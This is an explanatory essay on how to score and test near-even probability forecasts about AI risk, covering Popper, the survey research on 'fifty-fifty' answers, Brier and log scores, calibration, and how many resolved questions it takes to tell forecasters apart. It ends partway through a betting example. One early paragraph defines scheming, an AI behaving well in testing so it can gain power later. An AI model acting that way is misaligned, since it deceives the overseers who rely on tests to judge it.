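# How to test AI risk claims when the odds are near even

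## What it means for a fifty percent claim to be wrong

Researchers, investors and company heads often give a probability that AI will reach some ability, or do some harm, by some date. Many of the most serious of these forecasts are near 50 percent. A *near-even claim* gives an event a probability between roughly 35 and 65 percent. Neither outcome contradicts such a claim, because the speaker allowed for both.

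Such claims are common. In November 2026 the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. Paul Christiano, who sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation, put the risk of an AI takeover in the next year nearer 10 percent than 1 percent, and the chance of superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) at about a third unless the industry slows, as Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*. Cosmos Institute's *Not Even Wrong*, an essay critical of all such numbers, cites the chief global strategist of a large investment research firm, who told CNBC that it was 50/50 whether AI destroys humanity by mid-century.

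*Scheming* means that an AI behaves well in training or testing to gain power later for its own aims. Many writers call this *deceptive alignment*. Unlike a system that merely makes mistakes, a scheming system would pass its tests on purpose, so good test results alone cannot rule scheming out. *Takeoff speed* is how fast AI goes from roughly human-level ability to far beyond it. A takeoff of a few months would leave people much less time to notice and correct errors than one of twenty years.

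To check claims like these, forecasters turn them into *forecast questions*, which ask whether a stated event will happen by a stated date. A question *resolves* when someone settles it as yes or no. The *resolution criteria* are the written rules for settling it, and they specify which observations count, from which source and by what date. "Will it rain in London tomorrow?" is a poor forecast question until someone specifies the weather station, the hours and how many millimeters count as rain.

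### Belief and frequency

The word "probability" has two common meanings, and much of the quarrel over AI forecasts comes from sliding between them.

In 1662 John Graunt, a London merchant, found from parish death records that about 36 of every 100 children born in the city died before their sixth birthday. Anyone with the same records could repeat his calculation. A probability of this kind is a long-run frequency, which is how often something happens over many similar cases.

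The other meaning is degree of belief, or how confident a person is in something given what they know. Someone can give a meeting a 50 percent chance of being a waste of time without counting how many past meetings were. Under probability theory, such beliefs only have to be consistent with each other, so a person who gives rain a 70 percent chance must give a dry day 30 percent. Probabilities of AI takeover or extinction are all degrees of belief, since there are no past AI takeovers to count.

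Cosmos Institute, the source of both examples, argues that a probability of human extinction cannot be a frequency. A frequency needs a *reference class*, a set of similar events to count over, and human extinction has none. It could be classed with new technologies going wrong, catastrophes that strike a whole species, or unprecedented changes in the nature of intelligence. Each choice suggests a different number, and there is no principled way to choose between them. If the forecaster replies that the number is only a personal belief, then by the institute's argument it cannot be wrong about the world and so carries no information about it.

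That is close to right for a single number on its own, but too strong for a person who states many. The essay grants that when a good forecaster says 17 percent about hundreds of different events, and about 17 percent of them happen, the number becomes useful. Many degrees of belief taken together do produce a frequency, though it describes the forecaster's habits of judgment rather than any one event. The essay responds that good forecasters earn these records on short-range questions with plenty of precedent and quick feedback, and that a good record on elections may not carry over to the end of the world. This is a serious worry about extinction forecasts, but a much weaker objection to a forecast of what AI systems will do next year.

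### Popper's difficulty and his remedy

The philosopher Karl Popper held that a theory is scientific only if some possible observation would contradict it. One genuine counterexample refutes a universal law, which no number of favorable cases can prove. He complained that psychoanalysts could fit any human behavior into their theory, and he insisted that "criteria of refutation have to be laid down beforehand" (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper*).

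Probability statements do not meet this standard, as Popper himself pointed out, because no finite set of observations can logically contradict them. If a coin is fair, the probability of ten heads in a row is 1 in 1,024, and the probability of twenty is about 1 in a million. The probability shrinks as the run gets longer but never reaches zero. The fair-coin hypothesis even implies that long runs will occur now and then if the tossing goes on long enough. Observing many such runs doesn't refute the hypothesis either, because a defender can treat them together as one rare stretch of a longer sequence.

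Physicists nonetheless reject probability hypotheses all the time, and Popper argued that a rule of method justifies this. They agree to treat extreme improbabilities as ruled out, and never to explain an effect they can reproduce at will as a series of accidents. Under this rule, a single freak run of heads doesn't refute the hypothesis that a coin is fair, but a deviation in the same direction every time someone repeats the experiment does.

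Popper argued that with enough cases, it hardly matters where we set the cutoff for "extreme", even if the choice is arbitrary. For example, one person might reject the claim that a coin is fair when the result has less than 1 chance in 1,000, while a stricter person waits for 1 in 1,000,000. With 100 tosses, the first rejects the claim when the share of heads is more than about 16 percentage points from one half, and the second when it is more than about 24 points away. With a million tosses, the limits shrink to about 0.16 and 0.24 points, so both would reject the claim for a coin with any bias large enough to matter.

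The demand for a rule in advance applies fully to AI, since two people who disagree about scheming can agree today on what they would accept as a sign of it. The large numbers are mostly missing, because a gas gives a physicist an immense number of molecules to work with, while a forecaster of AI takeover has only one history. Popper was therefore strict about single events. He accepted reading "the chance that this man dies within the year" as a degree of belief only if a tested frequency guided the belief, and he noted that the figure depends on the group chosen, such as men of the same age or men in the same trade. Near-even claims about AI usually lack a tested frequency, so anyone who wants to test them has to build a substitute out of many smaller forecasts.

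### Three faults under one word

Critics who call a near-even claim "unfalsifiable" may be objecting to any of three faults, which call for different repairs.

One is that a single outcome is thin evidence. Suppose one forecaster gives an event 50 percent and a rival gives it 60. The event happens. The rival had given it 1.2 times as much probability, which is barely a reason to trust the rival more. Even a rival who had been completely certain would come out ahead by only 2 to 1. Compare a forecaster who said 99 percent and saw the event fail to happen: someone who had said 50 percent gave that outcome fifty times as much probability. No rewording of a near-even claim changes this arithmetic, but more questions do. If a forecaster says 50 percent twenty times and nineteen or more of the events happen, the forecaster's numbers are in trouble, since a fair coin does as well as that about once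 in 50,000 tries. (This supposes that the twenty questions are independent, which questions about AI often are not: one fast year can push many of them to yes together.)

A different fault is that nobody has defined the event. "AI takeover" might mean that an AI system commands an army, or that officials routinely sign what it drafts. Two people could live through the same decade and disagree in good faith about whether a takeover had occurred. Asking more questions doesn't help if they are just as vague. Better wording can remove nearly all of the ambiguity, but not all of it, because, as Popper pointed out, every test stops at some statement of fact that people decide to accept. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he compared this to a jury's verdict, which follows clear rules and may still be mistaken. Resolution criteria that name a source and a judge also settle a question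 through a decision that follows rules but may be wrong.

The remaining fault is that the result may come too late, only under some condition, or when nobody is left to see it. Popper traced part of the trouble with probability statements to missing time limits. "After every tail there will be a head" cannot be refuted, because the head may always come later, whereas "after every tail the very next toss is a head" can fail at once. A deadline likewise makes it possible to refute a claim that AI will one day scheme, but a deadline of 2050 still means waiting more than twenty years. Christiano's one in three for superintelligence applies only if the industry does not slow, so a slowdown would leave the estimate untested. Extinction is the extreme case, because nobody would be left to confirm it, and only people who bet against it could ever collect.

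Careful wording and extra questions help when the outcome of a forecast comes late or never, but they don't fully solve the problem. The usual approach is to ask about nearer events that should turn out differently depending on who is right about the distant one. Cosmos Institute also favors this approach and points to claims that safety researchers already test, such as whether a given training method produces deceptive behavior. But it acknowledges that these findings are hard to connect to a forecast of extinction. In the COVID pandemic, hospital figures fed into disease models, which could be tested against later deaths. No comparable model connects laboratory findings about AI to a probability of extinction. Nearer questions can therefore support or discredit the reasoning behind a number, but they can only partly test the number itself.

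The strategist's 50/50 claim has all of these faults. An editor could quickly settle what "destroys humanity" means, but the claim would still be about a single event with a mid-century deadline, and no one would be left to score it if it came true.

### When fifty percent means "I don't know"

People often say "fifty percent" when they have no considered opinion. Someone who has tossed a coin a thousand times may say "fifty-fifty" about the next toss, and so may someone asked about a football match between two teams they have never heard of. The coin tosser has evidence for the figure, so a few more tosses will not shift it. The person asked about the match is declining to guess, and might jump to 90 percent on learning that one side's goalkeeper is injured.

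Psychologists noticed this second use in surveys. When researchers asked people for the chance of fairly unlikely events, such as dying from breast cancer, the answers showed a spike at 50 that made no sense as an estimate. In *Fifty-fifty=50%?*, Fischhoff and Bruine de Bruin (1999) ran two studies and found that the spike appeared when people had to come up with a number themselves and vanished when they chose from a scale with the options printed on it. Interviews in which respondents thought aloud also suggested that people used "fifty-fifty" to mean they had no idea. *What Number is “Fifty‐Fifty”?*, a follow-up by Bruine de Bruin, Fischbeck and colleagues (2002), treats the excess 50s as a practical problem for analysts who use such answers to inform decisions.

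In *Measuring risk perceptions*, Bruine de Bruin and Carman (2012) asked 1,020 respondents to judge their chance of living or dying over the next ten years, and to say whether their answer was a good estimate or whether they did not know. Respondents explained 50 percent as "don't know" more often than they did other answers. The "don't know" answers were also less informative, since they were less closely related to people's age, illnesses and visits to specialists.

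The largest of these experiments had 5,366 Dutch participants. In *Measuring Subjective Probabilities*, Bruine de Bruin and Carman (2018) asked them eighteen questions, mostly about health, and randomly assigned each person to answer by typing a number, clicking on a line from 0 to 100, or clicking on such a line and then refining the answer under a magnifier. The share of answers at 50 percent was 10 points lower with the plain line than with typing, and 12 points lower with the magnifier. Those figures overstate the difference because the lines recorded each click to two decimal places, so hardly anyone could land on exactly 50. Rounding to whole numbers gives a fairer comparison, with drops of 4 and 5 points. Answers on the lines matched people's reported health and behavior at least as well as typed ones, so the lines had not simply replaced the fifties with random numbers. Fifty made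 up 11 percent of the rounded answers from people who were less at ease with numbers, against 7 percent for the rest.

The share of 50 percent answers that carry no information depends on the question and on the method of counting. Gouret (2015), in *What can we learn from the fifties?*, used an American survey from 1999 to 2001 about the future value of a $1,000 investment in shares. The survey first asked for the lowest and highest values a person thought possible, and then for the chance that the investment would end above certain amounts. Someone who has named $600 as the lowest possible value should be nearly sure of ending above $500, so an answer of 50 percent to that question contradicts their earlier answer. By this kind of check, at least 65 percent of the fifties carried no information. By contrast, *Nonresponse and Focal Point Answers to Subjective Probability Questions*, an analysis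 of a different American survey, attributes almost all the fifties on three of four questions to rounding. A person who rounds 46 to 50 is still reporting a real opinion, though less precisely.

Gouret found that fifties made up at most 70 percent of the empty answers he could identify. Most of the rest were other round numbers, so an answer of 40 doesn't by itself show that a forecaster weighed the evidence.

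These respondents were members of the public answering about their health and savings, and AI experts may well behave differently, but it takes little effort to check what anyone means by 50 percent. In 2008, the American Health and Retirement Study asked people who gave that answer to a question on share prices whether they meant that a rise and a fall were equally likely or were unsure about the chances. Another check is to ask for a range. Giustinelli, Manski and Molinari (2019), in *Precise or Imprecise Probabilities?*, let people give an interval for their chance of dementia late in life, and found that nearly half did not hold a precise probability. Insisting on numbers also helps. In an experiment with 1,202 people, Mandel and Irwin (2021), in *Facilitating sender-receiver agreement in communicated probabilities*, found that numbers, with or without accompanying words, were less prone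 to the fifty-fifty spike than verbal phrases alone.

A tester can adapt Gouret's consistency check to AI by asking a forecaster for the chance of the same event by 2028, 2032 and 2040. Consistent answers cannot fall as the deadline gets later, and for most events they should rise. Someone who answers 50 percent for all three dates either has no estimate or rules out the event first happening between 2028 and 2040, which is a strange view that needs a reason.

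## What scoring rules do with a forecast of fifty percent

A forecaster who gives different probabilities for different dates evidently has an estimate. Testing that estimate requires comparing it with what happens. A *scoring rule* is a formula that does this by turning a stated probability and an outcome into a grade.

The *Brier score* is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, where the outcome counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. A forecast of 70 percent scores (1 − 0.7)² = 0.09 if the event happens and 0.7² = 0.49 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better, from 0 for a perfect forecast to 1 for the worst possible. Glenn Brier of the US Weather Bureau proposed the score in a paper on grading rain forecasts.

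The *log score* is the logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to what happened. The logarithm of a number below 1 is negative, so many people drop the minus sign and treat the result as a penalty. With natural logarithms, a forecast of 70 percent gets a penalty of 0.357 if the event happens and 1.204 if it doesn't. The log and Brier scores differ most when a confident forecast is wrong. If the event doesn't happen, a forecast of 99 percent gets a Brier score of 0.98 and a log penalty of 4.6, while a forecast of 100 percent gets a Brier score of 1 and an infinite log penalty.

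### Why honesty gives the best expected score

Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, complained that forecasters were "playing the system" because it was often easier to work out which forecast would score well than to predict the weather. He wanted a score that gave them no reason to do this. A scoring rule is *proper* if forecasters expect their best score when they state the probability they believe.

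Some natural-looking rules fail this test. One such rule sets the penalty equal to the absolute difference between forecast and outcome, without squaring it. Someone who believes 70 percent and says so expects a penalty of 0.7 × 0.3 + 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.42, but would expect only 0.30 by saying 100 percent. Under this rule, anyone who leans even slightly toward yes minimizes their expected penalty by claiming to be certain.

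Squaring removes the temptation. Let p be the true chance of an event and q the probability that the forecaster states. With probability p the event happens and the Brier score is (1 − q)². With probability 1 − p it doesn't, and the score is q². The expected score is therefore

p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = p(1 − p) + (q − p)²

If an event has probability p and the forecast is q, the expected Brier score is p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = p(1 − p) + (q − p)², since both sides multiply out to p − 2pq + q². The term p(1 − p) depends only on the event, so no forecast can reduce it. The term (q − p)² is the penalty for stating something other than p, and it is zero only when q equals p. Forecasters don't know the true probability, but the same algebra works if p is what they believe, so they expect the best score when they report their belief.

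For the log score, the expected penalty is −p ln q − (1 − p) ln(1 − q). Its slope with respect to q is (q − p) / (q(1 − q)), which is negative when q is below p and positive when q is above it. The expected penalty is therefore lowest at q = p, so the log score is proper too.

### The same score whatever happens

A forecast of q = 0.5 gets a Brier score of 0.5², or 0.25, whether or not the event happens. Its log penalty is also the same either way, at ln 2, or about 0.693. Someone who has studied AI for ten years and someone who has never heard of it get the same score for saying 50 percent, so we can't learn anything about a forecaster from that score alone.

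Other scores are also hard to read on their own. In *Mirror, Mirror on the Wall*, an essay from the forecasting site Metaculus, the oracle of Delphi advertises a Brier score of 0.085. Even an ideal forecaster would need fairly easy questions to get that score, with true chances of around 91 percent or 9 percent. The essay then tries to judge forecasters without an outside comparison. It compares the score they get with the score they should expect if their own probabilities are right, which is q(1 − q) for a question they give probability q. As the essay acknowledges, people can cheat on this test by always saying 50 percent, because their expected and actual scores will both be 0.25.

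The score has to be compared with that of a *baseline forecast*, the probability that common knowledge, a market or a rival forecaster would give. In his paper, Brier scored ten real rain forecasts. He added the squared errors for "rain" and "no rain", which makes every score twice what it would be on today's scale. On today's scale, the ten forecasts averaged 0.095. It rained on three of the ten occasions, so a person who said 30 percent every time would have scored 0.21, and a person who said 50 percent every time would have scored 0.25. A forecaster who scored 0.23 would have done better than the person who always said 50 percent, but worse than someone who knew only how often it rains.

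Meteorologists often report the *Brier skill score*, which is 1 minus the ratio of the forecaster's score to the baseline's. Brier's forecasts have a skill of 0.62 against a constant forecast of 50 percent and 0.55 against a constant forecast of 30 percent. Always saying 50 percent is a weak baseline whenever people already know that an event is likely or unlikely.

Whether a near-even forecast about AI looks good or bad depends on the baseline it is compared with. The blogger Scott Alexander (2026), in *My AI Opinions*, gave a 50 percent chance that by 2034 AI will be intelligent enough to do 90 percent of knowledge-work jobs. Suppose a skeptic says 20 percent and an enthusiast says 80. If such AI arrives by 2034, the enthusiast scores 0.04 and the skeptic 0.64. If it doesn't, they swap scores. Alexander scores 0.25 either way, so he is certain to beat one of them and lose to the other.

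### The cheap retreat to the middle

Forecasters can also say 50 percent when they believe the probability is different. Meteorologists call any gap between belief and stated forecast "hedging", a word that elsewhere usually means vague wording. Jolliffe and Stephenson (2008) count hedging as beneficial to the forecaster if it improves the expected score. Under a proper scoring rule it never does, but it can worsen the expected score only very slightly.

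| Belief | Score if the event happens | Score if it doesn't | Expected score when honest | Expected loss from saying 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 55% | 0.2025 | 0.3025 | 0.2475 | 0.0025 |
| 60% | 0.16 | 0.36 | 0.24 | 0.01 |
| 70% | 0.09 | 0.49 | 0.21 | 0.04 |
| 80% | 0.04 | 0.64 | 0.16 | 0.09 |
| 90% | 0.01 | 0.81 | 0.09 | 0.16 |

Under the Brier score, someone who believes 70 percent but says 50 takes a certain loss of 0.25 instead of a loss of either 0.09 or 0.49. This raises their expected loss by only 0.04. The increase is the square of the distance between belief and forecast, so it is small near the middle. Anyone whose belief lies between 35 and 65 percent can say 50 and add at most 0.0225 to their expected loss. Similarly, under the log score, the person who believes 70 percent takes a certain loss of 0.693 instead of either 0.357 or 1.204, which raises their expected loss by 0.08.

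A proper scoring rule guarantees only that honesty gives the best score on average. It gives no reason to be honest to someone who mainly wants to avoid a bad score on one conspicuous question. Wilson and Ebert explain in *What does "hedging" a forecast mean* that forecasters who stay away from the extremes reduce their risk of a bad score on a particular forecast but also limit how well they can do.

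Reputation makes this trade more attractive, because readers are more likely to remember misses than to compute average scores. Suppose the public counts a miss whenever the outcome is the one a forecaster called less likely, and each miss hurts the forecaster as much as m extra Brier points. A person who believes 70 percent and says so has a 30 percent chance of a miss. Saying 50 removes that chance, because neither outcome was called less likely. It also adds 0.04 to the expected Brier score, so the forecaster does better by saying 50 when 0.3m exceeds 0.04. This happens when m is more than about 0.13, roughly half the 0.25 points that every fifty percent forecast receives. The scoring rule is still proper, but the forecaster is now also trying to protect a reputation.

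Alexander's own record shows how differently the two kinds of failure feel. In *Grading my 2018 predictions for 2023* (2023), he went through a list of five-year forecasts. He had given a 1 percent chance that the US would substantially overturn *Roe v. Wade*, the ruling that protected abortion rights, and the Supreme Court overturned it. He called this embarrassing and gave his whole section on American politics an F. He had also given 50 percent to each of four events that did not happen:

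- SpaceX would put its largest rocket into orbit.
- SpaceX would fly a person around the moon.
- American regulators would approve the drug MDMA for therapy.
- Far-right parties would stay out of power in six European countries.

He didn't comment individually on any of the four forecasts of 50 percent. Yet together they added 1.00 to his Brier total, slightly more than the 0.98 for *Roe*. He was right to be embarrassed about the 1 percent, which he later thought should have been 5 to 10. But the four fifties would have added the same amount if all four events had happened, so there was nothing in the result for him to notice.

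The same post contains Alexander's forecasts for 2028, which he expected people to mock. He gave a 50 percent chance to the release of a useful product along the lines of an AI with an internal scratchpad or a stable memory. Models that reason in a scratchpad before answering are now common. His forecast therefore scores 0.25, where a forecast of 90 percent would have scored 0.01, though he is unlikely to be mocked for the difference.

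People who say 50 percent may be reporting what they believe rather than being timid. Wilson and Ebert point out that avoiding extreme probabilities often improves scores because it lets forecasters say what they believe. Brier found that some of his colleagues' early complaints about the score came from disillusionment at how seldom they could predict rain with much confidence. An honest 50 and a cautious 50 look identical on a single question. Over many questions, luck averages out and caution still worsens the score, though it can take a long record to see the effect.

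### Are fifty percent predictions meaningless?

Alexander grades his yearly predictions by *calibration*, which is how closely stated probabilities match how often the events occur. For instance, he checks whether about 70 percent of the events he called 70 percent likely happened. Every year, some of his readers object that this check makes no sense at 50 percent. In April 2020 he agreed, asking them not to complain that such predictions "don't mean anything" because he knew it was true (Astral Codex Ten Podcast, 2020).

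In Alexander's next set of results, only two of his nine fifty percent predictions came true, according to *2020 Predictions*. That score depends on how he worded them, because "Trump is re-elected: 50 percent" expresses the same belief as "Trump is not re-elected: 50 percent". If he had worded all nine the other way, he would have had seven out of nine with the same beliefs. At any other level, negating a prediction moves it to a different group, as when 70 percent becomes 30 percent. A negated 50 percent prediction stays in the same group, so the writer's choice of wording decides whether it counts as a hit.

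A forecaster can exploit this freedom. Take any list of statements and toss a coin for each one. On heads, replace the statement with its negation, and on tails leave it alone. Then label everything "50 percent". If a statement had a chance p of being true, the version on the final list has a chance of

½p + ½(1 − p) = ½

Under a symmetric scoring rule such as the Brier score, a forecast of fifty percent gets the same expected score whatever the true probability p is, because p cancels out. If a forecaster gives fifty percent to every claim on a list and about half come true, the forecaster will look perfectly calibrated without knowing anything about the subjects.

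A version of the trick works at other levels, but only at 50 percent can someone use it without knowing anything about how likely the predictions are. Someone with 120 predictions that each have an 80 percent chance can negate 20 of them at random and expect 100 × 0.8 + 20 × 0.2 = 84 to come true, which is 70 percent. To pick the right number to negate, they have to know that the original chance was 80 percent. Random negation can also only move the hit rate toward 50 percent.

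The writer Rafael Harth replies that this makes cheating easier at 50 percent but does not make the predictions meaningless. He judges a prediction by how far its stated probability lies from the baseline, a distance he calls boldness. A 50 percent forecast for a coin toss has no boldness, and neither does an 80 percent forecast for something that everyone already puts at 80 percent. To stop people from mixing negated statements into their lists, he proposes always phrasing a prediction so that the stated probability is higher than the baseline.

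Suppose a forecaster names ten AI companies and gives each a 50 percent chance of releasing its next flagship model in a particular week next year. Without other information, the baseline for each statement is about 2 percent, or one week in 52. If about five of the ten come true, the forecaster must have inside information. Now suppose the forecaster had negated five of the statements, giving a 50 percent chance, for example, that a company will not release its flagship model in the second week of March. Someone who picked the weeks at random would also expect five of the ten statements to come true (5 × 0.02 + 5 × 0.98 = 5), so five hits would be no evidence of inside information. Harth's rule forbids the second list because 50 percent is below the 98 percent baseline for each negated statement.

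Some of Harth's readers objected that he had confused calibration with impressiveness. Someone who gives every statement a 50 percent chance and negates statements at random is perfectly calibrated but not impressive. Someone else might be very impressive at finding evidence but badly calibrated because they give all of it four times too much weight. Others added that giving a statement 50 percent is the same forecast as giving its negation 50 percent, so phrasing should not matter. Harth answered that he had meant to write about impressiveness, and that phrasing matters once people count how many statements on a list came true.

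The objectors are right that these are separate qualities and that the usual complaint about fifties concerns calibration, but Harth's rule still helps with calibration. Once the baseline sets the wording, the hit rate at 50 percent can be too high or too low, and the forecaster can learn from the error. If only one of the ten release dates is right, the forecaster strayed too far from the baseline.

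The rule is unnecessary, however, for anyone who has a number for the baseline, because comparing Brier scores does the same work and ignores phrasing altogether. If the baseline is b, the forecaster's expected advantage over it is

(b − p)² − (q − p)²

When the forecaster is right (q = p), the advantage is (q − b)², the square of Harth's boldness, and when the baseline is right (b = p), the forecaster loses by the same amount. In the example, a forecaster with inside information beats the baseline by an average of 0.48² = 0.23 per question, and one who picked the weeks at random loses by 0.23. Negating a statement changes neither figure, because q and b become 1 − q and 1 − b.

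No formula supplies the baseline. Forecasters who choose their own have a reason to pick one that makes them look bold, so one reader suggested letting a third party, such as a prediction market, set it. For AI by 2034, Alexander would follow Harth's rule by writing "it will arrive" when arguing with the skeptic, who puts the chance at 20 percent, and "it will not arrive" when arguing with the enthusiast, who puts it at 80.

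A fifty percent forecast can also matter before anyone scores it. Suppose a precaution against the theft of an AI model costs $1 million and would prevent a loss of $10 million. The precaution is worth buying if the chance of theft is above 10 percent. A company that had assumed a 2 percent chance should buy it after receiving a credible forecast of 50 percent.

### Splitting the Brier score

Allan Murphy, a meteorologist, showed in 1973 that the average Brier score over a set of questions splits into three parts:

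Brier score = uncertainty + miscalibration − discrimination

*Discrimination* means giving higher probabilities to events that happen than to those that don't. Calculating the parts requires sorting the forecasts into groups by stated probability. Let s be the share of all events that happened. For each group, let w be its share of the questions, P the stated probability and h the share of its events that happened.

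- Uncertainty is s(1 − s).
- Miscalibration is the sum over all groups of w(h − P)².
- Discrimination is the sum over all groups of w(h − s)².

Siegert's *Simplifying and generalising Murphy's Brier score decomposition* explains uncertainty, miscalibration and discrimination using two imaginary substitutes for the forecaster. The first knows only s, the overall share of events that happened, and always gives it as the forecast. The second corrects the original forecasts with hindsight, so if 70 percent of the events labeled "90 percent" happened, every 90 becomes a 70. Uncertainty is the first substitute's score. Miscalibration is how much the corrected forecasts improve on the originals, and discrimination is how much they improve on always saying s.

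A forecaster who always says 50 percent has only one group of forecasts, so h equals s and discrimination is zero. If half the events happen, uncertainty is 0.25 and miscalibration is zero. If a fifth of them happen, uncertainty is 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16 and miscalibration is (0.2 − 0.5)² = 0.09. The total is 0.25 in both cases because a 50 percent forecast is always off by 0.5, and 0.5² = 0.25.

The negation trick exploits this trade between the parts. On a list of unrelated questions, which answer counts as "yes" is often arbitrary. Merkle and Hartman (2018), in *Weighted Brier score decompositions for topically heterogenous forecasting tournaments*, point out that switching these labels changes the calibration and discrimination figures but not the Brier score. They suggest relabeling the answers at random many times and averaging the results, which pushes the share of yes answers on two-way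 questions toward one half. For someone who always says 50 percent, this raises uncertainty from 0.16 to 0.25 and lowers miscalibration from 0.09 to 0, while discrimination stays at zero and the total stays at 0.25.

Discrimination is therefore the part to look at when judging a forecaster who often gives probabilities near 50 percent. Suppose three people answer the same twenty questions about AI, and ten turn out yes. Ana gives 70 percent to ten questions, seven of which turn out yes, and 30 percent to the other ten, three of which turn out yes. Ben gives 50 percent to all twenty. Carla sorts the questions the same way as Ana but gives 90 and 10 percent.

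| | Uncertainty | Miscalibration | Discrimination | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana (70 and 30) | 0.25 | 0 | 0.04 | 0.21 |
| Ben (always 50) | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Carla (90 and 10) | 0.25 | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.25 |

Ana and Ben are both perfectly calibrated, but Ben's Brier score is 0.04 worse because he says 50 where Ana says 70. Ben and Carla have the same Brier score, although Carla can tell likely events from unlikely ones and Ben has shown no sign that he can. Carla is the more useful adviser, because a reader who knows her record can treat her 90s as 70s. Zhu and Ebert point out that statistical correction can repair calibration but cannot improve discrimination. No correction can recover from Ben's forecasts which events he thought more likely, if he had a view.

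Real forecasters show similar patterns. Merkle and Hartman compared four forecasting systems on 76 questions from a tournament sponsored by an American intelligence research agency. The system with the best discrimination had the worst calibration and finished last. The winner discriminated almost as well and was much better calibrated.

Discrimination also depends on the baseline, and the overall share of yes answers is often too easy to beat. Siegert examined forecasts of European summer temperatures from 1983 to 2009, a period of clear warming. On a version of the measure adapted to temperatures, the forecasts' discrimination was 0.079 degrees when compared with the long-run average, but only 0.043 when compared with a simple projection from the previous summer. Nearly half of the apparent skill came from the warming trend. AI abilities also have a strong trend, so a fair baseline for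 a claim about them should extend recent progress to the deadline.

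## How many resolved questions it takes to show a near-even forecaster wrong

A forecaster can beat a fair baseline on a handful of questions by luck. The *likelihood ratio* measures how much such a win should count. It is the probability one forecaster gave to what happened, divided by the probability another gave it. If a reader starts out thinking that two forecasters are equally likely to have the right probabilities, then after a ratio of 20 to 1, the reader should put the odds at 20 to 1 in favor of the one who is ahead.

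On a single question, a forecast of 50 percent can lose by at most 2 to 1 (1/0.5), even to a rival who was certain and right. A failed forecast of 99 percent can lose by as much as 100 to 1 (1/0.01). At the edges of the near-even range, 35 and 65 percent, the largest possible loss is about 2.9 to 1 (1/0.35).

There is no such limit on what a near-even forecaster can win. If a rival says 95 percent and the event doesn't happen, a forecast of 50 percent wins by 0.5/0.05, or 10 to 1.

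When questions are independent, their likelihood ratios multiply. A rival who is certain and right every time leads a forecaster who always says 50 percent by 2 to 1 after one question, then by 4, 8, 16 and 32 to 1. It therefore takes at least five questions to reach 20 to 1, a convenient standard because it corresponds to the 5 percent significance level that many scientists use.

### The average evidence in one question

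Most rivals are less than certain, so a question usually yields much less than 2 to 1. Suppose 50 percent is right and a rival says 60. When an event happens, the ratio in favor of 50 percent is 0.5/0.6 = 0.83, so the rival gains a little. When it doesn't happen, the ratio is 0.5/0.4 = 1.25. Because ratios multiply, their logarithms add, and the average logarithm gives the average progress per question:

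½ ln(0.5/0.6) + ½ ln(0.5/0.4) = 0.0204

Statisticians call this average the *relative entropy*, or Kullback-Leibler divergence. It is zero when two forecasts are the same and grows as they move apart. For a rival who gives a probability of q, it simplifies to −½ ln(4q(1 − q)). The natural logarithm of 20 is 3.00, so reaching evidence of 20 to 1 takes on average 3.00/0.0204, or about 147 questions.

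If the rival is right instead, events happen with probability q, and the average evidence against 50 percent is q ln(q/0.5) + (1 − q) ln((1 − q)/0.5) per question. The table gives the number of independent questions needed in each case.

| Rival says | Questions for 20 to 1 if 50 percent is right | Questions for 20 to 1 if the rival is right |
|---|---|---|
| 55% or 45% | 596 | 598 |
| 60% or 40% | 147 | 149 |
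| 70% or 30% | 34 | 36 |
| 80% or 20% | 13 | 16 |
| 90% or 10% | 6 | 8 |
| 95% or 5% | 4 | 6 |
| 99% or 1% | 2 | 5 |

Near-even claims are easy to tell from extreme ones and hard to tell from their neighbors. Close to 50 percent, the number of questions is roughly 1.5 divided by the square of the distance between the two forecasts, so halving the distance quadruples the work. A dozen or so good questions could settle whether 50 or 20 percent is nearer the truth about a class of AI events. Hardly anyone will ever collect the 600 it takes to separate 50 from 55. (Small probabilities are also hard to tell apart: if 1 percent is right, ruling out 2 percent takes about 960 questions.)

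The last few rows also show the effect of the 2 to 1 limit. On average, it takes four questions to discredit a rival who wrongly says 95 percent, but six to discredit the person who says 50 if the rival is right.

These figures are averages, and a single record can mislead. If 50 percent is right and the rival says 60 percent, about one record in eight still favors the rival after 147 questions. A tester who wants an 80 percent chance of ending at odds of 20 to 1 or better should plan for about 290 questions.

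Nechepurenko and Shuvalov (2026), in *Foresight Arena*, made a similar calculation for a public contest in which AI systems try to beat prediction market prices. For systems whose forecasts typically differ from the market's by 15 percentage points, they found that it takes about 350 independent questions to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a real advantage of 0.02 in the average Brier score, and about 1,400 to detect one of 0.01. They also simulated 350 questions for three forecasters who followed the true probabilities more closely than the market did. All three beat the market, by 0.003 to 0.005, but none by enough to rule out luck.

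### Betting against the forecaster

A tester doesn't have to fix the number of questions in advance. *The Language of Betting as a Strategy for Statistical and Scientific Communication* (2019), by the statistician Glenn Shafer, describes an alternative that builds on his work with Vladimir Vovk. A skeptic bets at the forecaster's own odds. At a forecast of 50 percent, a ticket that pays $1 if the event happens costs 50 cents, and so does a ticket that pays $1 if it doesn't. The skeptic starts with $1, which can be play money, never borrows, and places each bet before anyone knows the outcome.

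At even odds, a skeptic who puts the probability at 60 percent should bet 60 cents of each dollar on yes and 40 cents on no. The dollar becomes $1.20 if the event happens and 80 cents if it doesn't. These growth factors, 1.2 and 0.8, are the likelihood ratios 0.6/0.5 and 0.4/0.5. Shafer calls the growth factor the *betting score*. This split makes the money grow fastest in the long run if the skeptic is right, and it never risks everything on one outcome unless the skeptic is certain.

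In this invented example, a forecaster gives six questions about AI probabilities between 40 and 60 percent, while a skeptic expects faster progress.

| Question | Forecaster | Skeptic | Outcome | Factor | Skeptic's money |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 70% | yes | 1.4 | $1.40 |
| 2 | 50% | 80% | yes | 1.6 | $2.24 |
| 3 | 40% | 70% | no | 0.5 | $1.12 |
| 4 | 50% | 75% | yes | 1.5 | $1.68 |
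| 5 | 60% | 90% | yes | 1.5 | $2.52 |
| 6 | 45% | 81% | yes | 1.8 | $4.54 |

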